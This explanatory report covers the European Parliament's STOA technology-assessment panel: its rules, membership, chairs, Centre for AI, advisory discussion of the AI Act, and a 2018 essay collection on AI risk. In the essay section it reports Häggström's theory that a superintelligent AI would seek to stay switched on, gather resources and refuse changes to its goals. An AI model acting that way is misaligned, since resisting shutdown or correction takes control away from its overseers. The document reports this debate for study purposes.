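# The European Parliament's STOA panel and its work on artificial intelligence

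## What STOA is and how it commissions a study

The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) is the European Parliament's technology assessment body. Its members are Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who choose scientific and technical subjects, commission outside researchers to study them, and present the results to their fellow lawmakers. Since 1987, STOA has worked on subjects as varied as hazardous waste, forest fires, 5G and genome editing, and artificial intelligence has been one of its formal priorities since 2020. The initials come from an older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. A typical study still ends with policy options, which are courses of action open to lawmakers, and gives the advantages and drawbacks of each.

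Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects and of the choices it leaves to decision-makers. STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) defines it as evidence-based work that involves people and groups with a stake in the technology and that includes communication, because the aim is to help form public and political opinion. Several national parliaments have technology assessment offices, which, like STOA, belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA).

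The main argument for a parliament having its own office is that another body drafts the laws. In the EU, the European Commission, the executive, drafts them. The Parliament examines and amends the drafts, and adopts them jointly with the Council, where the national governments sit. In *STOA*, a short paper from the mid-1990s, the unit's head, Holdsworth, pointed out that a growing share of the drafts concerned science or technology, and that Parliament needed independent experts to scrutinise them. Wennrich, in *The STOA Programme of the European Parliament*, tied the need for independence directly to Parliament's role in reviewing Commission proposals. Without independent advice, MEPs would be checking the Commission's drafts against the Commission's own evidence. This argument covers only independence from the Commission. In 2023, panel members quarrelled over whether studies are also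 independent of the MEPs who order them.

### Origins and rules

In October 1985 the Parliament adopted a report by the MEP Rolf Linkohr on setting up an office for scientific and technological option assessment. Linkohr argued that only "an autonomous technology assessment office" could meet the needs of committees and political groups, as quoted in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. The Bureau of the Parliament, which runs the institution's internal affairs, decided to go ahead in June 1986. An 18-month pilot began in March 1987, and in September 1988 the Bureau made STOA permanent, on condition that it serve all the standing committees. STOA is less autonomous than Linkohr's phrase suggests, since MEPs direct it and a unit of the Parliament's administration runs it.

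STOA first worked under separate Bureau decisions. The Bureau gathered these into one text in 1999, and on 13 January 2003 it adopted the STOA Rules, which define the body and the conditions for its projects. STOA's *History and mission* lists later changes in April 2004, May and November 2009, and May 2015. The 2009 changes created the post of second vice-chair and required the panel to assess each project against its own priorities. The 2015 change allowed a larger panel. Under Article 1 of the Rules, STOA has two tasks besides studies: organising forums where politicians meet scientists and the wider public, and helping national parliaments develop their own technology assessment.

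### The panel and its staff

In the mid-1990s, according to Holdsworth, the panel had one member from each of the Parliament's 20 committees. The 2004 Rules reduced it to 15 members. *New rules for Parliament's scientific and technological options assessment unit*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, lists them as the Parliament vice-president responsible for STOA, four MEPs from the industry, research and energy committee, and two from each of five other committees. *Science and technology* (Kuljanic and Cunha, 2015) reports that the number rose to 24 in 2015, when the culture and legal affairs committees joined the original six. Kuljanic and Millar (2019) counted 25 members, and by the end of 2021 there were 27, from eleven committees.

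STOA's own page still listed 27 members from eleven committees in January 2026. Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists 28 members from twelve committees in its entry *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*, last modified on 9 June 2026. The entry closely follows the wording of STOA's page, so a twelfth committee may well have gained a seat in the first half of 2026, but only the figure of 27 has an official source.

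Some committees have more seats on the panel than others. In the membership list for the end of 2021, industry, research and energy held six seats. Agriculture, employment, environment, internal market and transport had three each. The other five committees had one each, including legal affairs and civil liberties, where much of the argument about AI liability and fundamental rights takes place. The vice-president held the last seat. Party balance is looser than in a committee. Wennrich noted that STOA is outside the committee structure, so the informal deals that divide committee seats between political groups do not automatically apply.

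Members serve for two and a half years, half a parliamentary term, and their committees can reappoint them. The panel elects a chair and two vice-chairs, who together with the vice-president form the STOA Bureau and prepare the meetings. The STOA Bureau is separate from the Bureau of the Parliament, which adopts the Rules. Panel meetings are public and webstreamed. Any MEP may attend, but only panel members can vote. Turnout can be low; minutes from STOA (2024) list five panel members as present at a meeting on 29 February of that year.

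The Scientific Foresight Unit does the panel's daily work. It is part of the directorate for impact assessment and European added value in the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. Marcus Scheuren has headed the unit since May 2022, and EPTA's *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)* lists him as its current head. The unit contains the panel's secretariat, a foresight service that dates from 2014, and the European Science-Media Hub, which works with journalists. It listed about 15 staff at the end of 2021, which largely explains why outsiders write most of the studies.

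### From proposal to publication

A study begins with a proposal from an MEP, a committee or another body of the Parliament. Demand can exceed what STOA is able to take on: for 2015 the newly elected members put forward more than 40 studies and workshops, by Kuljanic and Cunha's count. The panel discusses the proposals, usually with a recommendation from the STOA Bureau in hand, and may accept, modify, merge or reject them. STOA's *Projects* gives the four criteria of Article 6 of the Rules:

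- the relevance of the subject to Parliament's work;
- its scientific and technological interest;
- its strategic importance and its fit with the panel's priorities;
- the availability of scientific evidence on the same subject.

The fourth could mean either that a study needs enough existing research to draw on or that STOA should not pay for work somebody has already done. The third depends on the panel's declared priorities. On 13 February 2020 it adopted three: AI and other disruptive technologies, the European Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and quality of life. On 24 November 2022 it decided to concentrate further on these themes and renamed the first "Digitalisation & AI". AI proposals have therefore had an advantage at the selection stage for more than six years.

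The panel also has to choose the type of project. A technology assessment project covers advances that researchers already understand fairly well and identifies medium- and long-term challenges and opportunities. A scientific foresight project covers more uncertain developments, with possible effects 20 to 50 years away, and deliberately includes unlikely ones. It then compares existing law with those possible futures.

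Each project has a lead panel member, sometimes two. Eva Kaili and Ivo Hristov were the lead members for *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, a study on realistic fake videos made with AI. Work on it started in November 2020, STOA published it in July 2021, and the panel heard a presentation that October. It took eight months from start to publication, compared with 12 to 17 months for other digital studies in the same annual report, some of which were presented before they were published. The pace matters when a law is moving through Parliament at the same time. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021, halfway through the deepfakes project, and the finished study included policy options aimed at that proposal.

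The authors come from universities, research institutes, laboratories or consultancies, or work alone. STOA hires them through framework contracts or direct contracts. Under a framework contract, groups of institutions qualify for several years of work in a given field. In 2018 STOA signed one with 18 contractors in five fields. One regular partner is the European Technology Assessment Group, a consortium led by the German institute ITAS. The group already held a framework contract in 2009, according to the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB, 2014), and ITAS's *Policy advice to the European Parliament* reports that it has won the latest one too. A direct contract is negotiated with a single candidate, which is simpler and faster.

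In 2021 the Parliament's budget allowed up to €650,000 for STOA's activities on all subjects, and STOA committed €428,120 of it. Two new studies under the framework contract took 41.2% of that sum, or at most about €88,000 each, while 15 directly negotiated studies took 40.5%, or at most about €12,000 each. The accounts do not list the salaries of the unit's staff. Peer review took 0.3%, or roughly €1,300, so outside scientists can have done very little paid checking of finished work that year.

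While the authors write, the Scientific Foresight Unit manages the contract. The authors then present their findings to the panel, and the secretariat prepares the text for publication, often with a short "options brief" that sets out the policy options separately. STOA also contacts the relevant committees and arranges for the experts to present to them. It published 21 studies in 2021. In 2024 it published 13 studies and one briefing, according to ERA Portal Austria's *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025).

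The 2023 dispute arose over the step between presentation and publication. That October, the panel heard a study on pharmaceutical innovation and access to medicines while Parliament was fighting over a reform of EU medicines law. Science|Business' *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy* (2023) reports that the study went online on 27 October and disappeared three days later. The secretariat blamed a clerical error, saying it had published the study before the authors had answered questions from two panel members. These were the chair, Christian Ehler, and Pernille Weiss, who was steering part of the reform through Parliament and whose draft was closer to the drug industry's position than the study was. The industry's European federation had also sent comments, which the secretariat forwarded to the authors.

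The study returned on 23 November with a question-and-answer section added. Other members were not satisfied. The Rules let the panel withhold a study while outside scientists review it, but nobody had asked for a review. Maria Manuel Leitão Marques, a Socialist member, warned of a "dangerous loophole" if any member could hold up a study by disagreeing with its conclusions. Some members thought they should ask only political questions and stay out of the academic process, while others wanted to ask about method to improve the work. It was also unclear whether the lead panel member should be involved in a study before its presentation.

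On 18 January 2024 the panel endorsed guidelines for conducting and publishing studies, according to its minutes (STOA, 2024). Six weeks later it heard a study on academic freedom and told the secretariat to send the members' written questions to the author, then finalise the study for publication. Members can therefore still question a study before it is published. The medicines case is evidence that they can also delay one, but weaker evidence that they can change its findings, since the only change Science|Business reported was the added section.

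### What a study counts for

A STOA study has no legal force and does not commit the Parliament to anything. Under the standard notice at the back of STOA's publications, the authors are solely responsible for the content, and their opinions should not be taken as an official position of the Parliament. Parliament forms its position through committee reports, as CORDIS's *Busquin to head Parliament's scientific assessment panel* explained in 2004, and the committees may use STOA's work but do not have to. It is therefore nearly always wrong to cite a STOA study as a finding of the European Parliament.

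People also credit STOA with work it did not do, because the Parliament has several sources of research and their publications look alike. The reference code does not distinguish them, since the deepfakes study and EPRS's *Future Shocks 2023* (2023), a survey of global risks that is not STOA's, both have numbers beginning EPRS_STU. The cover and closing pages are a better guide, since a STOA study names the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology or the "Scientific Foresight Unit (STOA)". The policy departments, which write studies for particular committees, are also separate, and the European Parliament lists them apart from STOA on its page of committee research.

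In September 2020 EPRS published two studies that bear directly on AI law but that STOA did not commission, one on an EU framework for the ethics of AI and one on civil liability for damage that AI causes. Both came from the European Added Value Unit, which estimates what the EU would gain by acting jointly. They are easy to confuse with STOA's studies, but they do not belong in an account of STOA's influence.

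That influence is hard to establish even for studies that are certainly STOA's. STOA gave two reasons in its own entry in a January 2017 version of EPTA's comparative table: legislation seldom quotes studies, and policymakers consult many sources on any one topic. A direct and objective measure was still a goal, so STOA offered indirect signs. One was the panel's growth from 15 to 24 members, which it took as proof of interest among MEPs. The growth does show that committees wanted seats, but not whether anyone used the studies.

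STOA also surveyed the 15 MEPs then on the panel and a sample of the Parliament's staff at the start of 2014. The MEPs agreed strongly that they needed impartial, science-based information, and they considered STOA a credible source. They thought it could improve the quality of the information, the format of its products and the way it promoted itself, especially to MEPs outside the panel. STOA's summary gives no response numbers. The MEPs were giving opinions on studies they had chosen themselves, so their praise is weak evidence that the studies had influence. Their criticism is more informative. If the panel's own members thought that other MEPs did not know STOA well enough, many of those more than 700 MEPs were probably voting on technical laws without having seen its work.

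More recent annual reports list the draft laws and resolutions to which each study is relevant. For the deepfakes study, these include the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The lists help identify where a study might have had an effect, but they record only STOA's intentions. Showing an effect would require an amendment or committee report that cites the study, or a negotiator who acknowledges using it.

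## Chairs, members and the Centre for Artificial Intelligence

STOA's chair leads the STOA Bureau and speaks for the panel in public, but cannot order a study alone. At least eight MEPs have held the post. In the table, EPP is the European People's Party, the largest centre-right group in the Parliament. S&D is the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats, the largest centre-left group, called the Socialist group until 2009. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

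| Chair | Group | Country | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolf Linkohr | Socialist | Germany | – |
| Alain Pompidou | – | France | – |
| Antonios Trakatellis | EPP | Greece | – |
| Philippe Busquin | Socialist | Belgium | from 2004 |
| Paul Rübig | EPP | Austria | – |
| António Correia de Campos | S&D | Portugal | – |
| Paul Rübig (again) | EPP | Austria | from 22 October 2014 |
| Eva Kaili | S&D | Greece | from about 2017 to early 2022 |
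| Christian Ehler | EPP | Germany | since 10 March 2022 |

Busquin was a former EU research commissioner, as CORDIS noted when the panel elected him. From Busquin onwards, every change of chair on the list was between the centre-left group and the EPP. This looks very much like an informal deal between the groups, though Wennrich noted that STOA need not follow such deals.

The year of Kaili's first election as chair is an inference. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A new STOA Panel for the new European Parliament* (2014) records that Rübig's second period as chair began with a two-and-a-half-year term, which would have ended in spring 2017. When the panel elected Kaili on 24 October 2019, Kuljanic and Millar wrote that she was continuing in the role from the previous parliamentary term.

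Her new term was also for two and a half years, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Meet the new Members of the STOA Panel* (2019), so it was due to end in spring 2022. The European Chemical Society (EuChemS) notice *Christian Ehler is the new STOA chair* dates his election to 10 March 2022. The poster for a STOA workshop that October, *Quantum and Chips* (2022), names him as chair. Kaili became a vice-president of Parliament in January 2022, so she may have left the chair some weeks before Ehler took it.

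### What Kaili and Ehler wanted

When Rübig returned as chair in 2014, he proposed five themes for STOA. They included mobility for a world of 10 billion people, natural resources and health, but not AI. Kaili, newly elected to the Parliament, became first vice-chair the same day. Five years later, when Kaili was chair, STOA devoted its first event of the new parliamentary term to AI.

That event was a workshop in Brussels on 29 January 2020, three weeks before the Commission published its White Paper on AI, the policy paper that preceded the AI Act. *Artificial intelligence made in Europe* (Kritikos, 2020) reports that Kaili described AI as a battlefield between people who wanted transnational control of its uses and people who favoured digital protectionism and local solutions. She asked how Europe could achieve digital sovereignty without protectionism. She wanted enforceable, principle-based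 rules to protect privacy, fundamental rights and democracy, including positive obligations to build in qualities such as transparency and explainability. She also wanted the EU to check whether its existing laws were adequate for AI.

Kaili's argument was mostly about the form of the rules. In Kritikos's account, she named no use of AI that the law should restrict, while the main speaker, Commission Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager, called for caution with high-risk uses in healthcare and transport.

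In December 2022, nine months after Ehler's election, Belgian police arrested Kaili in an investigation into whether Qatar and Morocco had paid for influence in the Parliament. She denies the charges, and the allegations do not concern STOA's work. Three years later she was still awaiting trial (Brezar, *Three years on, former MEP Kaili still awaits trial*, Euronews, 2025). In February 2026 a Belgian appeal court found that investigators had not violated her immunity (LaPresse, *Qatargate court of appeal rules immunity remains intact investigation may continue*, 2026). In September 2026 the investigation was still open and she remained a main suspect, according to Euractiv's *Qatargate : la police belge interroge un ancien commissaire grec*.

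Ehler had steered Horizon Europe, the EU's €95.5 billion research programme, through the Parliament, and his plans for STOA were mainly about science itself. Soon after his election he told Science|Business, in *Ehler eyes watchdog role parliaments science think tank*, that the panel should become a full think tank and an "arbiter and watchdog" for science and academia in Europe. He wanted academic freedom written into the EU treaties and its condition checked every year. His main example was Hungary, which had moved against gender studies departments and passed a law that forced the Central European University to move from Budapest to Vienna. STOA launched the European Parliament Forum for Academic Freedom the same year.

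He also wanted a place where lawmakers could get objective scientific advice. The Commission has its own research service, the Joint Research Centre, as well as a Scientific Advice Mechanism, but Ehler thought neither was fit for the task. In his view, the Commission's procedures mainly reconcile the interests of its own departments. His argument is close to the original case for STOA. AI came up in the interview only in passing, alongside quantum computing, as a field in which the EU was trying to build knowledge.

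Research Professional News quoted Ehler praising STOA's "non-partisan nature". His part in the 2023 medicines dispute made that harder to maintain. The chair said relatively little about AI, but it remained one of the panel's formal priorities.

### The present Bureau and members active on AI

The panel chose its current leaders on 24 October 2024, at its first meeting after that year's European elections. *Linking tech, science & policy* (Filote and Furman, 2024) lists Ehler as chair, Lina Gálvez (S&D, Spain) as first vice-chair and Ivars Ijabs (liberal Renew Europe group, Latvia) as second vice-chair. The STOA Bureau consists of these three and Victor Negrescu (S&D, Romania), the Parliament vice-president responsible for STOA. Mairead McGuinness held that role in 2014 and Ewa Kopacz in 2019.

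All three elections were by acclamation, and the term is again two and a half years, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament's Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024). The term therefore covers all of 2026, and the next election should fall in the first half of 2027, probably in spring. Kaili and Ehler were each first vice-chair before becoming chair. If that custom continues and the chair keeps alternating between the two groups, Gálvez is the obvious successor.

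Ijabs has been second vice-chair since 2019. The first vice-chair in Ehler's first term was apparently Ivo Hristov, the S&D member who led the deepfakes study with Kaili. The evidence is thin. It comes from a 2023 copy of an encyclopedia article, *Science and Technology Options Assessment*, which gives Hristov's country as Austria although he is Bulgarian.

Among the ordinary members of the 2019–2024 panel, Alexandra Geese (Greens, Germany) and Maria Manuel Leitão Marques (S&D, Portugal) spoke about AI at a meeting of parliamentarians in December 2020. Geese discussed bias, pointing to the lack of data about women in healthcare and to how funders allocate money for AI research. Leitão Marques discussed the Parliament's proposed framework for the ethics of AI. The MEP in charge of that framework, Ibán García del Blanco, belonged to the Parliament's temporary Special Committee on Artificial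 Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) and was not speaking for STOA. Committees like this one did much of the Parliament's political work on AI, and STOA was one of several advisers.

### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence

The panel established its Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) by a decision of 19 December 2019. Kaili announced it at the end of the January 2020 workshop and said the event marked its establishment, which is probably why some accounts date the centre to 2020.

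She announced an ambitious remit. By Kritikos's account, the centre would coordinate efforts on AI, provide expertise and a place for public debate, and set global standards, although a panel of MEPs has no power to set them. A year later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Repository* (2021) described a more realistic task. C4AI would produce studies, organise public events, serve as a platform for exchanging information, and explain what AI can and cannot do and its ethical, legal, economic and social implications. The EU was now the one trying to influence global standards, and C4AI hoped to improve the quality of the discussion around that effort.

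C4AI worked within STOA, based on the panel's decisions. The repository mentions no separate members, staff or budget, and the contact address is STOA's. In practice, "Centre for AI" seems to have been a name for STOA's work on AI more than a separate organisation.

The repository's contents support that reading. It is a five-page list of links to publications, blog posts, videos, events and e-books. Of the 39 publications, 25 are STOA's and 14 come from other parts of EPRS. None is credited to C4AI. Thirteen of the STOA publications appeared after the centre was founded. Nine of these are short notes with titles beginning "What if", including four about using AI against the coronavirus. The remaining four publications are full studies, published between March and June 2020. STOA's studies take long enough that work on these almost certainly began before C4AI existed. The list also includes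 the European Added Value Unit's two studies of September 2020.

STOA held AI events well before it had a centre. The repository lists eleven, beginning with an October 2017 workshop on whether to fear the future. Only three took place after the decision to found the centre: the January 2020 workshop, the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law in November 2020, and an annual lecture that December on digital human rights and the lessons of the pandemic.

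The panel's most substantial new activity was its work with other parliaments. On 11 September 2020 it agreed to a partnership on AI with the Global Parliamentary Network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The network included members of parliament from 42 countries and had set up a group on AI after they asked for one in October 2019. The network's chair, Anthony Gooch, had spoken at STOA's January workshop.

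The partners announced the arrangement on 2 December 2020 at an online meeting with 120 members of parliament and more than 100 parliamentary staff (García Higuera, 2020, *STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces*). The meeting covered what the pandemic had taught governments about AI, and in one session members compared their parliaments' initiatives. Kaili called the partnership an important milestone for the governance of AI.

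The partners also planned joint communication projects and a "Legislative Observatory on AI". García Higuera did not say when the observatory would start or what it would collect. Its name suggests a service for tracking AI laws in different countries, which would have been useful to parliaments then drafting their first ones. There is little sign that it became a lasting part of STOA's work.

### The advisory board and the draft AI Act

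STOA also had an International Advisory Board (INAB) of outside experts on AI. On 24 June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, panel members met the board to discuss the draft. Boucher and Pierer's account of the meeting, *STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), attributes most remarks to unnamed "participants", so it is often unclear whether an expert or an MEP was speaking. The board members broadly agreed with the draft's aims and approach but had criticisms of how it would work.

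The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, banning some, putting requirements on a high-risk category and leaving most unrestricted. It relied largely on two annexes, one listing the programming techniques that counted as AI and the other listing high-risk uses. The Commission could update both, but several participants expected the lists to become outdated quickly and leave the EU institutions always catching up. They suggested using criteria or principles to decide what counts as AI and how risky it is. The final Act replaced the list of techniques with a definition based on characteristics such as autonomy and the ability to infer outputs from inputs, but it kept a list of high-risk uses that the Commission can amend.

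Sorting AI systems by use raised further problems. Some participants thought that low-risk uses, such as targeted content online, could add up to serious harm when they happen very often. Others noted that discrimination by an AI system is serious even outside the areas the draft treated as critical, such as employment and law enforcement. A law organised around particular uses could also miss general-purpose AI, models that can do many different tasks, which participants thought might become much more important.

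They were right on that last point. The Act adopted in 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the 2021 draft lacked. Providers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

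The warning was early, since the meeting took place well over a year before the release of ChatGPT, but it is poor evidence that STOA changed the law. Boucher and Pierer report a suggestion, without proposed wording or a named supporter, and other people pressed the same point during the three years of negotiation. Filote and Furman went much further on the EPRS blog in 2024, saying that the panel had "played a crucial role in shaping" the EU's AI regulation, but they named no article or amendment that came from STOA.

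Much of the discussion was about enforcement. The draft left it to national authorities, guided by a board of member-state representatives and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Some participants feared that the law would be stricter in some countries than in others, and some wanted a group of experts to advise the board on technical questions, which the Commission had already said it intended to create. The final Act provides for a scientific panel and an advisory forum, and both were active by November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities still enforce most of the Act, so the concern about uneven enforcement remains.

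Participants were also uneasy about who would check that a system met the rules. Providers know their own data and algorithms best, but they have a conflict of interest when they assess their own systems. Outside authorities would need access to the data, which some firms might refuse without guarantees about how it would be used. Some participants suggested a market of independent auditors who could check a system without revealing its secrets. The advisers' concern had less effect here, as the Act as adopted still lets providers assess most of the high-risk systems on its list themselves.

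The draft also drew criticism because it gave consumers no way to complain or seek a remedy. It banned manipulation only where the provider intended it, whatever the harm done. The final ban covers techniques with the objective or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour, and people can complain to the authorities that supervise the market.

### What became of the centre

Boucher and Pierer ended their July 2021 account by inviting readers to follow C4AI and the advisory board on STOA's website. The website now has a page called *AI-related activities*, which STOA wrote or revised after the AI Act came into force in August 2024. The page does not mention the centre, the board or the OECD partnership, and it refers to EPTA for cooperation with other parliaments. It closes with C4AI's old statement of purpose, almost word for word, but with STOA as the body that "aims to contribute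 to the quality and coherence of discussion".

EPTA's *European Parliament* still described C4AI in the present tense in November 2026, but the entry's "recent examples" of STOA's work include a study of mental health during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the wording is probably several years old. Filote and Furman's review of the 2019–2024 term, which is better evidence, lists the Forum for Academic Freedom and the European Science-Media Hub among STOA's achievements but omits the centre. The panel seems to have stopped using the name between July 2021 and October 2024, though it may never have formally closed the centre. The work on AI continued under STOA's own name.

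Some MEPs now want a new body to cover much the same subject. In June 2026 the *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), published on Italian MEP Dario Tamburrano's website, asked the political group leaders for a permanent committee on AI and robotics. On 12 November the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) presented the resolution mainly as a call for parliamentary scrutiny, but the resolution also proposed a "European Parliament AI observatory".

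According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), the observatory would be an administrative unit supporting the parliamentary committees. It would evaluate the effects of existing AI laws and analyse how AI affects democratic processes and the balance of power between the EU institutions. The newspaper reports no role for STOA, although C4AI's purpose was to advise committees on AI. The proposal is "budget-neutral", so the unit would have to use the Parliament's existing money and staff. The Scientific Foresight Unit would be a natural source of both, in which case the observatory could end up either inside STOA or competing with it for the same few people.

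## Studies of AI's dangers and ethics

In March 2018 STOA published *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2018), a collection of four opinion essays on whether AI endangers humanity. The collection grew out of a workshop on 19 October 2017, at which the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that human life has been improving and will probably continue to improve. A computer scientist, a policy researcher, a statistician and a philosopher then debated whether that optimism should extend to AI. Each later wrote an essay "on their own terms and in their own style" (Boucher, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, 2018). Philip Boucher of the Scientific Foresight Unit managed the project.

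María Teresa Giménez Barbat, the Spanish liberal MEP who had asked for the workshop, warned in her foreword against legislating on problems that do not exist, and treated the fear of a superintelligence turning on humanity as exaggerated. Her foreword is an unreliable guide to the essays. In the Parliament's Spanish edition, Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, she says one author estimates AI's economic value at $30 billion, but his essay gives $50 trillion.

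### Bentley, Brundage and Häggström

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought people feared AI because they did not know how engineers build it. He reduced decades of research to three "laws". The first is that intelligence develops only when hard and varied problems require it. Police software that reads number plates would not become more intelligent even if it could rewrite itself, because its task does not require it to.

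His second law is that intelligence needs the right structure, not just more computing power. He concluded from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no algorithm outperforms all others on all problems, that each new kind of problem needs a newly invented structure. This reads too much into the theorem, which averages over every possible problem, including the vast majority that have no pattern to learn. Real problems have a lot in common, and a single method can do well on many of them.

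The third law concerns testing. A system that sorts objects by one feature with ten possible values can encounter ten kinds of object. With a hundred such features it can encounter 10<sup>100</sup>, and any change to the design may break something that used to work. Bentley therefore expected testing to take exponentially longer as systems improved, offsetting the gains from faster computers. He also complained that scare stories distract people from AI already in safety-critical products. He wanted road tests and certification for driverless cars, new driving tests for their owners, and rules to stop personalised news services from polarising their audiences.

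Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at Oxford, wrote about the benefits of AI in *Scaling Up Humanity*, noting that there had been "little systematic discussion" of how exactly it might help people in the long term. His optimism depended on the assumptions that developers would learn to make powerful systems pursue the intended goals without resisting human control, that nobody would use AI to seize undue power or wealth, and that companies and states would avoid races in which they neglect safety to get ahead.

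On those assumptions, he expected AI to speed up almost any task, including scientific research, and eventually free people from having to work. He thought living standards in such a society could at least match those of the best human lives so far. He also expected AI to improve cooperation. Agreements on arms control or the environment often fail because nobody can check compliance, and AI could do much more of the checking. Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to analyse data without decrypting it, could keep private information hidden even from the AI.

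Brundage acknowledged that governments abuse surveillance and that AI could sustain a worldwide dictatorship. The same monitoring system could be used for good or for abuse, so its benefit depends heavily on who runs it. He gave no probability that his conditions would hold. His essay is a good argument for trying to meet them, but it gives no reason to expect a good outcome.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, at first thought "rational optimism" was a contradiction in terms. He regarded both optimism and pessimism as "biased distortions of the evidence at hand", a phrase he repeated in Häggström (2024), *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*. He was willing to call one attitude rational, that of estimating the uncertainties as accurately as possible and acting as if today's choices may affect the outcome.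 The world may be too chaotic for anyone to predict the effects of those choices, but nobody knows whether it is, so he thought it made sense to try.

Häggström also took unemployment and autonomous weapons seriously. At the workshop, Pinker had argued that only a madman would build a swarm of robots that used facial recognition to attack people, and that lone madmen do not build modern technology. Häggström replied that large organised teams had been developing weapons of mass destruction for more than seventy years.

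Most of his essay, though, was about superintelligence, AI that clearly surpasses humans across the whole range of intellectual abilities. His argument combined two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a machine will not become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that machines with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and improving their own software.

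Keeping the final goal unchanged is another of these intermediate goals. Häggström used the standard example of an AI that runs a factory and aims to make as many paperclips as possible. If it considered switching its goal to conserving ecosystems, it would judge the switch by its present goal and reject it because it would lead to fewer paperclips. People would therefore have to give the machine acceptable goals before it became too powerful to correct, a task known as alignment. Häggström divided this task into the technical problem of getting goals into a machine and the ethical problem of which goals to choose and who should choose them. He thought the work could take decades, so it should start even if superintelligence was decades away.

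Häggström called the theory plausible but open to revision. The philosophers Müller and Cannon later objected that it used the word "intelligence" ambiguously. Häggström defended the theory in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

### Where Bentley and Häggström disagree

Häggström argued that the risk of catastrophe is real only if AI will eventually reach superintelligence and might then do something dangerous. He described Bentley as disputing the first condition and Pinker as disputing the second. That was a fair account of the workshop, but in his essay Bentley disputed both. He saw no evidence that a superintelligent machine would want to hurt anyone, because people would shape AI to their needs as they have shaped crops and pets.

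Bentley told the workshop that AI "does not, and will never," have the general intelligence to pose a significant threat, according to *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017). Häggström was less certain, saying that superintelligence might come within decades, within centuries or never. He cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, whose median estimate for human-level AI was 2050.

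He gave the human brain as a counterexample to "never", because it is a physical system that can deal with problems it has not met before. Bentley accepted that brains can do this, but pointed out that they use many specialised structures, which evolution tested over billions of years. Both men accepted that general intelligence exists in nature and is hard to build, but they disagreed about whether engineers could produce it much faster than evolution did.

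To defend "never", Bentley would have to show that no such route exists. His three laws are reasons to expect slow progress, but they do not rule out success, since evolution overcame the same obstacles. Häggström had less to prove, because he only needed a chance large enough to prepare for. He would still have to show that the intermediate goals he described appear in machines people build, that developers might fail to correct them in time, and that work done now would help. He argued for all this from theory and reported no experiments. Expert essays like these can show which assumptions a disagreement depends on, but they cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe, and four authors are too few to show what experts in general believe.

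Bentley's expectations about general AI have fared badly. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, without a new algorithm for each task. Exhaustive testing has evidently not slowed development as his third law predicted. He also dismissed as hype a survey estimate of a 50% chance that AI would surpass humans at all tasks within 45 years, though it is too early to say whether the estimate was right. Häggström came closer when he asked, in Häggström (2017), *On Tegmark's Life 3.0*, written days after the workshop, what evidence anyone had that the breakthrough was not just a few years away. His second question, whether a superintelligence might do something dangerous, is still open because nobody has built one.

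### Metzinger's charter and artificial suffering

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, wanted to discuss risk management instead of optimism and pessimism. His argument did not depend on whether Bentley or Häggström was right. He argued that when the stakes are high enough, even costly precautions against an unlikely risk are worthwhile. He asked the EU to draw up a charter on AI immediately and to begin work on a global one. He expected that without binding rules everywhere, companies would move research to countries with lax safety standards, much as they move profits to tax havens.

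Metzinger's essay contains fifteen recommendations, which fall under six headings.

| Problem | What Metzinger asked the EU to do |
|---|---|
| Falling safety standards | Draft an EU charter, start work on a global one and strengthen international cooperation |
| AI arms race | Ban research on offensive autonomous weapons in the EU, study how much autonomy is acceptable in defensive ones, and lead a diplomatic effort to prevent a race |
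| Artificial consciousness | Ban research that aims at it or risks creating it, and fund work on the science and ethics of machine consciousness |
| Social cohesion | Share productivity gains fairly, investigate a basic income or negative income tax, and study retraining schemes |
| Research ethics | Add a code of conduct for researchers to the charter and train specialists in AI ethics |
| Slow political institutions | Develop new forms of governance that can respond much faster |

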